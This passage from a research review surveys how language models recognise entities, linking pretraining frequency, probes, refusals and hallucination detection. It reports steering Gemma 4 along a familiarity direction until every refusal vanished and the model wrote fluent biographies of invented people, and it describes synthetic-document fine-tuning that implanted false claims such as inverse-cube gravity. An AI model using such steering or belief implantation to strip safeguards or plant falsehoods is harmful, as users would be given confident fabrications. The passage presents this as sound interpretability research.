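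Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured how far pageviews and exposure differ. They used OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish all the training data, and indexed the data's 7.4 trillion tokens so they could look up how often any phrase occurs. They drew 5,000 random Wikidata entities of each of five types (people, places, organizations, works of art and products), and for each type kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Each count includes the entity's other names, except ambiguous ones such as "us" for the United States, which a language model removed.

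The table gives the average rank correlation of each of three measures with the training counts. Pairwise judgments come from asking a model which of two entities is more popular and turning its many choices into a ranking.

| Measure | All 2,000 entities | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pageviews | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Pairwise judgments, OLMo 3 7B | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
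| Pairwise judgments, OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Pageviews separate very common entities from very rare ones well, but they rank entities poorly within either group. The overall figure of 0.755 is also inflated, because Mozafari and colleagues left out the middle of the range. If pageviews are this noisy for rare Polish entities too, Brzezinka's correlations probably understate how closely the Bielik models' familiarity scores follow exposure.

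Among the least mentioned entities, the models' own judgments of popularity match the mention counts better than pageviews do. This is some evidence that familiarity is graded, since an on/off signal that was off for all these names would not rank them. The evidence is weak for people, where the correlation among the least mentioned is about 0.14 in both models. It is about 0.5 for products, but a product's name may indicate how common it is.

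An entity's count also depends on which of its names are included. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an entity's total mentions from its mentions under one exact form of its name. This matters for familiarity because Che and Li found that an entity's common name activates the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 more strongly than its rare one. A player with 10,000 mentions under one name and 10 under another could therefore register as known or unknown, depending on which name the prompt uses.

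### How many mentions a usable fact needs

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how often a subject and an attribute must appear together in pretraining data before a model stores the relation between them in a simple form. They tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J.

For a relation such as the instrument a musician plays, they approximated everything the model does between the subject's vector s and the vector o that produces the answer with a single linear formula:

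o ≈ W s + b

Researchers estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of the relation, then tested the formula by editing vectors inside the model. For example, they used W to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that succeed is called causality. A causality near 1 means that the relation is almost perfectly linear in the model.

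Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subject and the attribute appear in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens of training batches, which gave them counts for each stage of training as well as for the end. GPT-J's batches were not available, so they counted across the documents of its training corpus instead.

Causality was above 0.9 on average once the subjects and attributes of a relation co-occurred often enough.

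| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The threshold held at every tested stage of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A relation that reached the threshold early in training also had a linear form early. Smaller models may need more exposure, though three models are too few to establish this.

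These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they do not mean that a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn one musician's instrument. A model also does not need a linear form to answer correctly. The stars and constellations in the dataset co-occurred about 21 times on average, but OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars when the prompt included five examples. The causality for that relation was only 44%. The thresholds therefore indicate when a fact becomes easy to read and edit in the subject's vector, and a model can recall many facts well below them.

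Researchers can also estimate frequency from the vectors. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on causality and similar measures to predict how often an attribute, such as the name of a band, appears in the training data. Trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, it came within a factor of ten for 65% of the attributes, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Individual predictions could be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 from Prince William's entry and 131 from Prince Harry's.

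### Recognition with few mentions, facts with many

A model might need far fewer mentions of an entity to recognize it than to learn a particular fact about it, because only some mentions state that fact. Suppose that 1,000 documents mention a local politician. Most are lists of candidates and attendees, 40 give her party and 5 give her birthplace. All 1,000 could make her name familiar, but only 5 could teach the model where she was born. The model would therefore recognize her name before it learned her birthplace, even if it learned equally well from every mention.

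Reading more about a person does not help a model answer a question if the additional text omits the answer. In Merullo and colleagues' OLMo models, causality scores correlated more strongly with how often the subject and attribute appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared at all (0.66). Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about the subject no longer correlated with accuracy.

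Kandpal and colleagues also showed that this dependence is causal. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that mention both the subject and the answer of selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents but changed little on those that had few, because the original model already got most of those wrong. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in continued pretraining, where facts about rare entities produced only small, brief gains and the models never learned several of these entities.

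To show that recognition comes earlier, a study has to follow both in the same model. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They asked saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in training questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each point, they fitted a regression that predicts the model's choice from how often each entity had appeared in training so far, its position in the question and its true value (here, the country's area). They then measured how much less accurate the regression became when they dropped each predictor in turn.

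In 15 of 18 versions of the task, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices after 9 billion tokens of training depended most on how often it had seen each name, and it picked the more frequent one. Partial knowledge of the facts cannot explain this, because the model did the same in 8 of the 9 versions that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. Later in training, the model tended to favor a position in the question. On the question about area, the true values began to affect its choices only after about 400 billion tokens, and after about 1 trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model. They never did in the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

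Chan and colleagues also trained small models on text in which all countries appear about equally often. The early preference for common names was much weaker in these models, which suggests that unequal exposure causes it.

The order of these stages fits the idea that familiarity precedes usable facts, but the evidence is limited. The model might prefer common names only because it tends to produce common words, with no signal at the entity's name, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether it represents frequency internally. The names were also far from rare. Luxembourg appears about 6.8 million times in the training corpus, so if its mentions were spread evenly, the 32-billion model had seen the name roughly 12,000 times by the 9-billion-token mark. Comparing areas also requires more than recalling them, which may have delayed the last stage.

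In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2 for entities that appear exactly once, wrote multiple-choice questions from the text around them, and compared the results with those for frequent entities. They also trained probes on the model's activations to separate correct from incorrect cases.

| Model | Accuracy, seen once | Accuracy, frequent | Probe, seen once | Probe, frequent |
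|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.6% | 86.5% | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.9% | 87.7% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 68.2% | 92.2% | 84.3% | 72.3% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that models store rare facts but often fail to express them. The gap between 53.6% and 84.3% does not establish this because, as they caution, the two columns measure different things. Like the uncertainty feature in Gemma 2B, the probe may partly detect which questions are hard. A more informative result is that the probe works about as well for entities seen once as for frequent ones, although accuracy is much lower for those seen once.

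Accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing does not necessarily mean that a single mention is enough to learn something. The answer options and the wording of a question can give hints, and the search for exact strings misses mentions under other names, so some of these entities were probably not as rare as they seemed. Ye and colleagues also tested questions about events after the training data ends, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 33%. That score is not a fair baseline, because they had removed every such question that any of their models could answer without options.

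None of these studies measures how a familiarity signal at the name varies with the number of times the model saw that name. Brzezinka measures the signal without the counts, and Mozafari and colleagues pair the counts with only the model's stated judgments. The annotated corpus in *LMEnt* would make this experiment possible. It contains about 993,000 entities with exactly one hyperlinked mention, 2.2 million with 2 to 10, 967,000 with 11 to 100, 141,000 with 101 to 1,000 and 13,000 with more. Applying a familiarity probe and a set of questions about the same entities to each group would show how many mentions the familiarity signal and correct answers each require.

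## Changing refusals in Gemma 4, and models that never refuse

Of the twelve models in Brzezinka's popularity study, Bielik 11B has the familiarity score that follows popularity most closely, but it never declined to answer a question in that study. Gemma 4 12B declines often, although its score is among those that follow popularity least closely. A model can therefore have a familiarity signal that doesn't lead it to refuse. Brzezinka examined how familiarity and refusal are linked by steering Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction and by counting refusals in the largest model of each family.

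### Steering Gemma 4 12B

The steering experiment used the same question and the same famous, obscure and invented athletes as the first Bielik study. Without steering, Gemma 4 12B declined to describe 24% of the famous athletes, 81% of the obscure ones and 64% of the invented ones. It declined at least as often for real but obscure athletes as for invented ones, so its refusals do not track whether a person exists.

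Brzezinka first checked whether the familiarity signal predicted these refusals. Among the famous athletes it did, with the concentration measure separating the names Gemma declined from the others at an AUROC of 0.955, though it declined only seven. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the signal in the middle layers scored about 0.6, which is not clearly above chance. Activations in the last layers separated declined from answered names in this group with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but those layers are so close to the output that they may simply contain the first word of the reply.

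The familiarity direction d is the average vector for famous athletes minus the average vector for obscure and invented ones, scaled to length 1. Brzezinka took both averages at the last token of the prompt, after layer 30 of 48, and steered at that layer:

x → x + α · (‖x‖ / √3840) · d

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the residual stream vector and 3,840 is its number of entries. A positive α pushes toward "famous" and a negative α toward "unfamiliar". Since √3840 is about 62, an α of 8 adds a vector 13% as long as x, and an α of −24 adds one 39% as long. These pushes are much smaller than those in the Gemma 2 refusal experiment, but Brzezinka applied them at every position instead of at a few chosen ones.

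The experiment covered 13 values of α and 5,040 answers. The table shows the share of athletes that Gemma declined to describe.

| Athletes | No steering | α = 8 | α = −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not given |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | not given |

The refusal rate changed steadily as α moved in either direction. It fell from 73% to zero for obscure and invented athletes together, and Gemma then wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. Brzezinka repeated the two extremes with five randomly sampled answers per athlete and got nearly the same result, with refusals at 98% for famous names at one extreme and about 2% for unfamiliar names at the other.

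As a control, Brzezinka steered with three random directions of the same length. None of them produced a refusal in Polish, but they damaged the text. Between 39% and 100% of their outputs failed at least one of four automatic checks, for empty, repetitive, non-Polish or jumbled text. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, every output from the random directions failed. No output from the familiarity direction failed a check.

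This shows that not every large push makes Gemma decline. It does not show that only the familiarity direction does, because a model that produces garbled text cannot produce a refusal either. A stronger control would use a direction that also comes from real differences between prompts, such as the difference between athletes and cities, and that leaves the text fluent. The automatic checks also provide little information about the content of the steered answers.

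### A separate refusal direction near the output

Brzezinka also built a refusal direction at layer 44 by subtracting the average vector for answered names from the average for declined ones, using only the obscure and invented athletes. Pushing against this direction with an α of −12 cut refusals on those athletes from 73% to 36%. Pushing along it raised their refusals by only 5 to 7 points, partly because the rate was already high, and had no effect on famous athletes. A general refusal direction should also make the model decline questions about famous athletes. This one may have had no effect on them because it was built without them.

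The cosine similarity between the familiarity and refusal directions is −0.14. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so the overlap is not due to chance. The negative sign is expected, since familiarity should oppose refusal. But only about 2% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other, so the two directions are different.

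The two may still be linked despite their low similarity, because the layers between 30 and 44 can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. Measuring how far steering at layer 30 moves the vector along the refusal direction at layer 44 would test this.

Brzezinka had initially hypothesized that pushing along the familiarity signal might not affect unfamiliar names, because the signal failed to predict which of them Gemma declined. The steering result also contradicted this hypothesis, since pushing along the signal removed every refusal. A signal can have influence despite a weak correlation within a group, because its values may vary too little within the group for the influence to show.

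### Whether ordinary refusals take this route

Brzezinka states several limits on these results. The experiment covers one model and one type of entity. Each group has 42 names, so the 24% baseline for famous athletes has a 95% interval of 14% to 39%. The averages used to compute the familiarity direction group obscure names with invented ones, so the direction may also encode popularity, existence or spelling. The experiment also tested both directions on the same athletes used to compute them, which may inflate the effects.

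Brzezinka partly addressed the last concern by building the familiarity direction from only some of the athletes. This direction separated the remaining famous and unfamiliar athletes with an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.802 for the original direction, and the two directions were almost identical. But this check used stored activations and did not steer the model on new names.

The most important limit is that steering acted at every position, including the answer tokens. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that Gemma itself uses this direction to control them when it processes a name. Brzezinka suggests intervening only at the last prompt token, on new names, or tracing the effect through later layers. Such an experiment could adapt the exchanges that Che and Li ran on Gemma 2.

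1. Build d from one set of athletes and keep the others for testing.
2. Run the model on a famous and an obscure test name, and record v = x · d for each at the last token of the prompt.
3. Give the famous name's prompt the obscure name's value, x → x + (v_obscure − v_famous) d, at that token only, and let the model answer.
4. Compare the rise in refusals with the ordinary gap between the two groups.

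Gemma declined 24% of famous and 81% of obscure athletes, a gap of 57 points. If the exchange raised refusals on famous athletes to 65%, it would reproduce 72% of the gap, and d would account for most of the ordinary difference. If refusals rose only to 27%, it would reproduce about 5%, and the model would hardly use d in practice, however strongly steering along d affects refusals. A second run could make the same exchange while holding the vector's component along the layer 44 refusal direction at its original value. If the extra refusals disappeared, the effect of familiarity would pass through that later direction.

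The outcome is hard to predict from the steering result, because in Gemma 2 2B the exchanges had much smaller effects than strong steering.

### Which models decline, and about what

Brzezinka compared refusals using the answers each family's largest model gave in the accuracy test, plus five answers about each of 80 invented entities.

| Model | Declined, real entities | Declined, invented entities |
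|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Bielik 11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

These counts come from matching answers against a list of Polish refusal phrases. As a check, a language model also classified all the answers about real entities. Its labels matched the list's on 99% of them, and it labeled 542 of Gemma's answers as refusals. The check matters because an earlier, shorter list had failed in the first study. Its only match was a song title, and it missed both refusals that a language model later found among 2,520 Bielik answers about athletes.

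Gemma 4's refusals depend heavily on the type of entity. It declined to answer 58% of questions about real athletes, 64% about writers and 52% about musicians, but only 3% about cities. Familiarity alone can't explain this, because in the first study Gemma 4 had a clearer familiarity signal for cities than for athletes.

Brzezinka attributes the difference to caution about biographies, applied on top of the familiarity signal. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* treats limits of knowledge and human values as separate reasons to decline, and questions about private people could involve both. Questions about people are also harder. A model can say that an unfamiliar Polish place name is a village in Poland and will often be right, but describing an unfamiliar person in one sentence requires at least an occupation.

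Refusal behavior also varies within a model family. In the first study, Brzezinka counted the athletes for whom a model declined in all five answers. Gemma 4 12B did so for 7 famous, 28 obscure and 24 invented athletes, while the smaller Gemma 4 model did so for none. The request for a one-sentence answer may discourage refusals, and Brzezinka did not try other wordings on Bielik. But Gemma 4 12B declined some questions despite the same request, so the wording doesn't prevent refusals in every model.

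Refusal may depend on two separate quantities, a signal that an entity is unfamiliar and a threshold for acting on that signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that models abstained more or less often when researchers changed either their internal representation of confidence or their decision threshold. All the questions had answers, so the result concerns confidence, not name recognition. Bielik may never refuse because its signal never reaches the threshold, or because the signal has no connection to refusal. Steering Bielik strongly toward "unfamiliar" could distinguish these explanations, since refusals should appear only if the connection exists. Brzezinka has not tested steering on the models that never refuse.

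A refusal can also make a false claim, such as that a real entity does not exist. In Che and Li's rerun of the Gemma 2 steering experiment, the questions were about real entities, but responses that rejected the entity or the question's premise rose from 43 to 105 out of 400.

### Using the signal as a gate

If a model has the signal but doesn't act on it, other software can. A gate checks the familiarity score before the model answers, and if the score is low, it declines or searches first. Brzezinka compared the probe with semantic entropy over five answers for this use. None of the test names were in the probe's training data. The table shows AUROCs for two tasks, separating real from invented entities and separating real entities that the model mostly gets wrong from those it mostly gets right.

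| Model | Real or invented, probe | Real or invented, semantic entropy | Right or wrong, probe | Right or wrong, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.764 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.871 | 0.477 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.585 | 0.722 | 0.782 |

The probe is clearly better than semantic entropy at detecting invented names. Semantic entropy is near chance for Qwen3, probably because Qwen3 knows almost nothing about the real names either, so its answers vary as much for real names as for invented ones.

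Semantic entropy is more consistent for wrong answers, but none of the differences between the best and second-best methods is statistically significant. Qwen3 was mostly right on only 7 of the 240 real entities and PLLuM on 25. Gemma's score of 0.409 is worse than chance because the judge counted most of its refusals as correct, and it refused mainly on unfamiliar names. It answered about 149 entities and was mostly right on 13, too few to give a reliable score.

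Brzezinka also simulated the gate and scored it by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. AURC is calculated by ranking the questions from safest to riskiest by the gate's score, finding the error rate for the first question, the first two, the first three and so on, and averaging these rates. Suppose a model gets two of five questions right. If the gate ranks those two first, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and the AURC is 0.29. If it ranks them last, the AURC is 0.87.

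| Model | No gate | Probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.600 | 0.712 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.944 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.922 | 0.852 | 0.811 |

Averaged over the four models, semantic entropy does better (0.708 against 0.797), but nearly all of its advantage comes from Gemma, where the judge's treatment of refusals distorts the scores. Without Gemma, the averages are 0.817 and 0.825. The probe needs one pass over the question, while semantic entropy needs five complete answers and another model to group them. Only the probe can be used to send a question to a search tool before the model writes anything.

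The gains are still modest because the models are wrong about most of these entities, and no ranking can change that. Brzezinka writes that the probe beats a gate based on pageviews alone for Bielik, but the AURC values are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for pageviews, which would favor pageviews. Brzezinka also didn't connect the gate to a search tool, so the experiment shows only which questions it would have sent to one. A gate like this would decline or delay answers about obscure people and places more often than answers about famous ones.

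Surface cues can also inflate such a probe's scores. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that question wording alone accounts for most of the performance of probes that score 0.97 to 0.99 at separating answerable from unanswerable questions on a standard benchmark. On the Polish names, the probe beat the letters-only classifier in all four models, so its scores reflect more than spelling.

### Invented entities in long answers

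A gate that checks the question can't detect an invented name that first appears in the answer. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such names in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Several of them also helped find the Gemma 2 features.

They asked five open chat models for long, detailed answers on topics such as medicine, law and biography. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked each name, date, quantity and citation in the answers as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two categories as hallucinated, gave every token the label of the entity it belongs to, and trained a probe on the model's activations:

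p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector at one token, about 95% of the way through the network, and w and b are learned. The output p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens, because often only one of them is wrong, as when only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be false. A second version also trains small changes to the model's weights, a technique called LoRA, which makes the signal easier to read.

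The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on general topics | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. On short answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary entropy of the next-token probabilities scored higher (0.938) than the simple probe (0.918). On long answers, a probe trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than one trained on long answers.

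Asking the model directly works much worse. When Obeso and colleagues asked each of the two Llama models whether a sentence from its own answer contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

The probe probably detects more than unfamiliar names. Dates are among the most common entities in the answers, and a year such as 1948 is familiar to any model even when it is the wrong year. The labels also require an entity to be correct in its sentence, so a real person in a false claim counts as hallucinated. The probe also works on mathematics, which involves no entities. A probe attached to one model can detect hallucinations in text that another model wrote, though its AUROC typically drops by 0.02 to 0.04. It therefore can't depend only on the state of the model that made the error. It may measure how plausible a statement is to the model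 it is attached to.

Errors in Claude's labels limit how well any probe can score. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Even the best probe is too unreliable for routine use. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, it catches about 70% of hallucinated ones in long answers. In an answer with 80 correct and 20 hallucinated entities, it would flag about 14 of the hallucinated ones and 8 of the correct ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false.

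Obeso and colleagues also ran the probe while the model answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Whenever any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and declined to answer.

| Model | Attempted, no gate | Correct when attempted, no gate | Attempted, gate | Correct when attempted, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 48.8% |
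| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% | 27.9% | 19.1% | 50.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 11.3% |

Without the gate, Qwen 2.5 7B attempted the most questions and got the fewest of them right, while Llama 3.1 8B declined nine in ten.

The gate removes 83% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, but also 55% of its correct ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would give 212 correct and 549 wrong answers without the gate, and 96 correct and 95 wrong answers with it. The remaining answers are more reliable, but Obeso and colleagues call this trade-off impractical for real use.

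Some models whose weights were trained along with the probe also began to express doubt, though they had not been trained to. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave a wrong name for a referee and immediately added that it could not confirm the name. The evidence is a handful of examples, and the effect appeared only when the probe read the last layer and the training did little to preserve the model's other behavior. Similar settings made Llama 3.1 8B's general answers worse, and a judge preferred them to the original model's in only about a third of comparisons.

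## Entities added or removed after pretraining

In the experiments so far, models learned the names from their pretraining text. Developers also train models on new material afterwards, some of which concerns people, products and events that the pretraining text never mentioned. Continued pretraining on Polish text made familiarity follow popularity more closely in the PLLuM models, but fine-tuning typically uses far less text. After fine-tuning, a model might state facts about a new person even though its known-entity feature stays inactive at the person's name.

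Researchers have added knowledge with question-and-answer pairs, biographies of made-up people, and synthetic documents that resemble ordinary text. Most measured only the model's answers, and those who examined the model's internals usually studied something other than recognition.

### Question-and-answer pairs

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions, such as who founded an organization or where a town is. They varied the share of questions whose answers the model did not already have. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model each question with ten sets of four examples, and each time collected the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They labeled a question unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions.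 The label seems reliable, because even after fine-tuning the models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered other questions less accurately. Gekhman and colleagues summarized this with a fitted formula:

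test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of the training examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

Accuracy also fell on facts that the model had known securely, meaning that its most likely answer was right with all ten sets of examples. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions about these facts at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on secure facts stayed above 98%. Accuracy fell less steeply on types of question that did not appear in the training set.

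Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Another possibility is that the new facts overwrite old ones. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long it trained. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because the replacement removes both the unsupported answers and the new facts. The model also answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% when it answered everything.

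These measurements all come from one model's answers, and the labels "known" and "unknown" apply to facts, not entities. One fact labeled unknown is that a place called Benedict lies in Hubbard County. The model's guesses included Louisiana and New Mexico, but it may still have recognized Benedict as the name of a place. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning made any entity more familiar.

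*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning new facts weakens a model's attention to the key entities in a question, and that the model then answers wrongly because it relies too much on the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of known material late in training restores the attention and greatly reduces the errors. In Gemma 2, the unknown-entity feature also lowers attention to a name, so fine-tuning might weaken attention through the familiarity signal, though it could do so in many other ways.

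### Biographies of made-up people

Nobody outside Google can check which names were in PaLM 2-S's pretraining data. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training small models from scratch only on synthetic biographies. The main model has 44 million parameters and eight layers. Its training data described about 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 of them in training and kept the other five for testing, so a good score requires more than remembering a sentence.

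Each name combines a common first, middle and last name from lists that allow 810 million combinations. People the model has read about therefore have the same kind of name as people it has not, so spelling does not indicate which are which. The comparisons of real and invented names in Polish lacked this control.

Zucchet and colleagues measured knowledge by the loss on each attribute, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right value. A model that knows the list of 100 possible majors but nothing about individuals would give each major a probability of 1%, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6. The no-knowledge baseline is the average of the corresponding losses for all six attributes. A loss below this baseline shows that the model knows something about particular people, while a loss above it means that the model is confidently wrong. For example, a model that gives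 90% to the wrong major and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 has a loss of about 6.9 for that attribute.

The model learned in three stages. It quickly learned which attribute values are possible and reached the baseline, stayed there for a long time, and only then began to learn which person has which attributes. The length of the middle stage was almost proportional to the number of people.

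During this plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that recall requires. At the position just before an attribute value, attention to the name rose steadily. The early-layer attention that combines the parts of a name into its last token had appeared earlier, within a few hundred training steps. To test whether these patterns matter, the researchers retrained the model from scratch, supplying attention weights from a copy that had trained for longer. When those weights came from after the plateau, the new training run had no plateau.

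The model develops the mechanism for reading a name before it learns anything about the person. This doesn't show that the model recognizes people before it learns facts about them, because the same mechanism processes names it has never seen. Zucchet and colleagues did not look for a familiarity signal at the name. Their evidence that the model distinguishes names it has seen from names it hasn't comes from its predictions, which they also tested on 16,000 people absent from the training data.

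For these unseen people, the loss rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, about when the model began to learn real attributes, because it had started to make confident false predictions about them. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its confidence gave some indication of whether it had seen a person. By this measure, the difference between seen and unseen people appears at the same time as knowledge of their attributes. In OLMo 2, by contrast, a preference for common names appeared well before usable facts. But names in ordinary text vary enormously in frequency, while everyone in the main biography experiment appeared about equally often.

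### What happens when new people arrive

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps, it forgot much of what it had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. It forgot more when there were more new people. With longer training, the model learned about the new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced how much it had forgotten by the end but did not prevent the initial drop.

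The researchers considered whether fine-tuning had disrupted attention or changed the associations stored in the MLP sublayers. Attention patterns barely changed. They also trained a network with a single hidden layer and no attention to associate 8,192 random vectors with 30 possible answers, and it showed the same early loss of old associations when trained on new pairs. They conclude that new associations mainly corrupt the old ones in the MLP sublayers.

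This result conflicts with the finding that new knowledge weakens attention to entities, but both may hold in their own settings. A biography sentence contains little besides a name and the type of attribute, so a model has few other words to rely on, while questions that require reasoning offer more.

In another run, the model was pretrained on text about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. It learned the frequent people well, but its accuracy on the others was only about 50%. Fine-tuning on the others raised this to almost 70%, without the rapid drop that fine-tuning on new people causes. Models therefore seem to learn facts more easily about people who appeared in pretraining than about new people. But the model could already answer about half of the questions about the less frequent people, so the result may reflect partial knowledge of their attributes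 rather than familiarity with their names.

### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates pretraining more closely than fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs does. One language model writes thousands of news articles, papers and textbook passages that take a claim for granted, and the target model trains on them as ordinary text. Anthropic researchers described the method in 2025 as a way to change what models believe, which could be used for safety tests and removing knowledge, among other uses.

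Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly such beliefs hold. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages for each claim. The claims ranged from plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025) to absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For comparison, they also put the claims in a prompt and edited them directly into the weights.

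Most of the tests examined the models' answers. A model trained on documents used its new belief in tasks only indirectly related to it, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. It also usually kept the belief through a four-turn debate against a second model. Models given the claims in a prompt used them too, but often abandoned them under pressure, and editing the weights worked poorly. Belief in the absurd claims remained fragile. For example, the model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

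Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, using the model's activations at layer 35 on the final token of ordinary statements. They then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe tended to classify the implanted version as true and the real version as false. It gave similar results for claims that appeared only in a prompt, even though the model abandoned those claims in debate, so passing this test does not mean that a model holds a belief firmly.

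In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one Llama 3.1 8B model and left out 20 others. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects to tell false statements from true ones, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. Where it succeeded, it may have relied partly on style, since the synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does.

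These results don't measure whether a model recognizes a name. The probes are applied at the end of a statement and test whether the model represents it as true. Most of the claims also concern subjects the model already knew, such as Indonesia or the golfer Dustin Johnson, so the training changed what it associated with a familiar entity. The closest evidence about recognition is a change in refusals. When asked about events after its training data ended, the original model declined about half the time, with a reply that the event was too recent, while the fine-tuned models declined about 20% of the time. The training may have made the event seem familiar, or it may only have supplied an answer.

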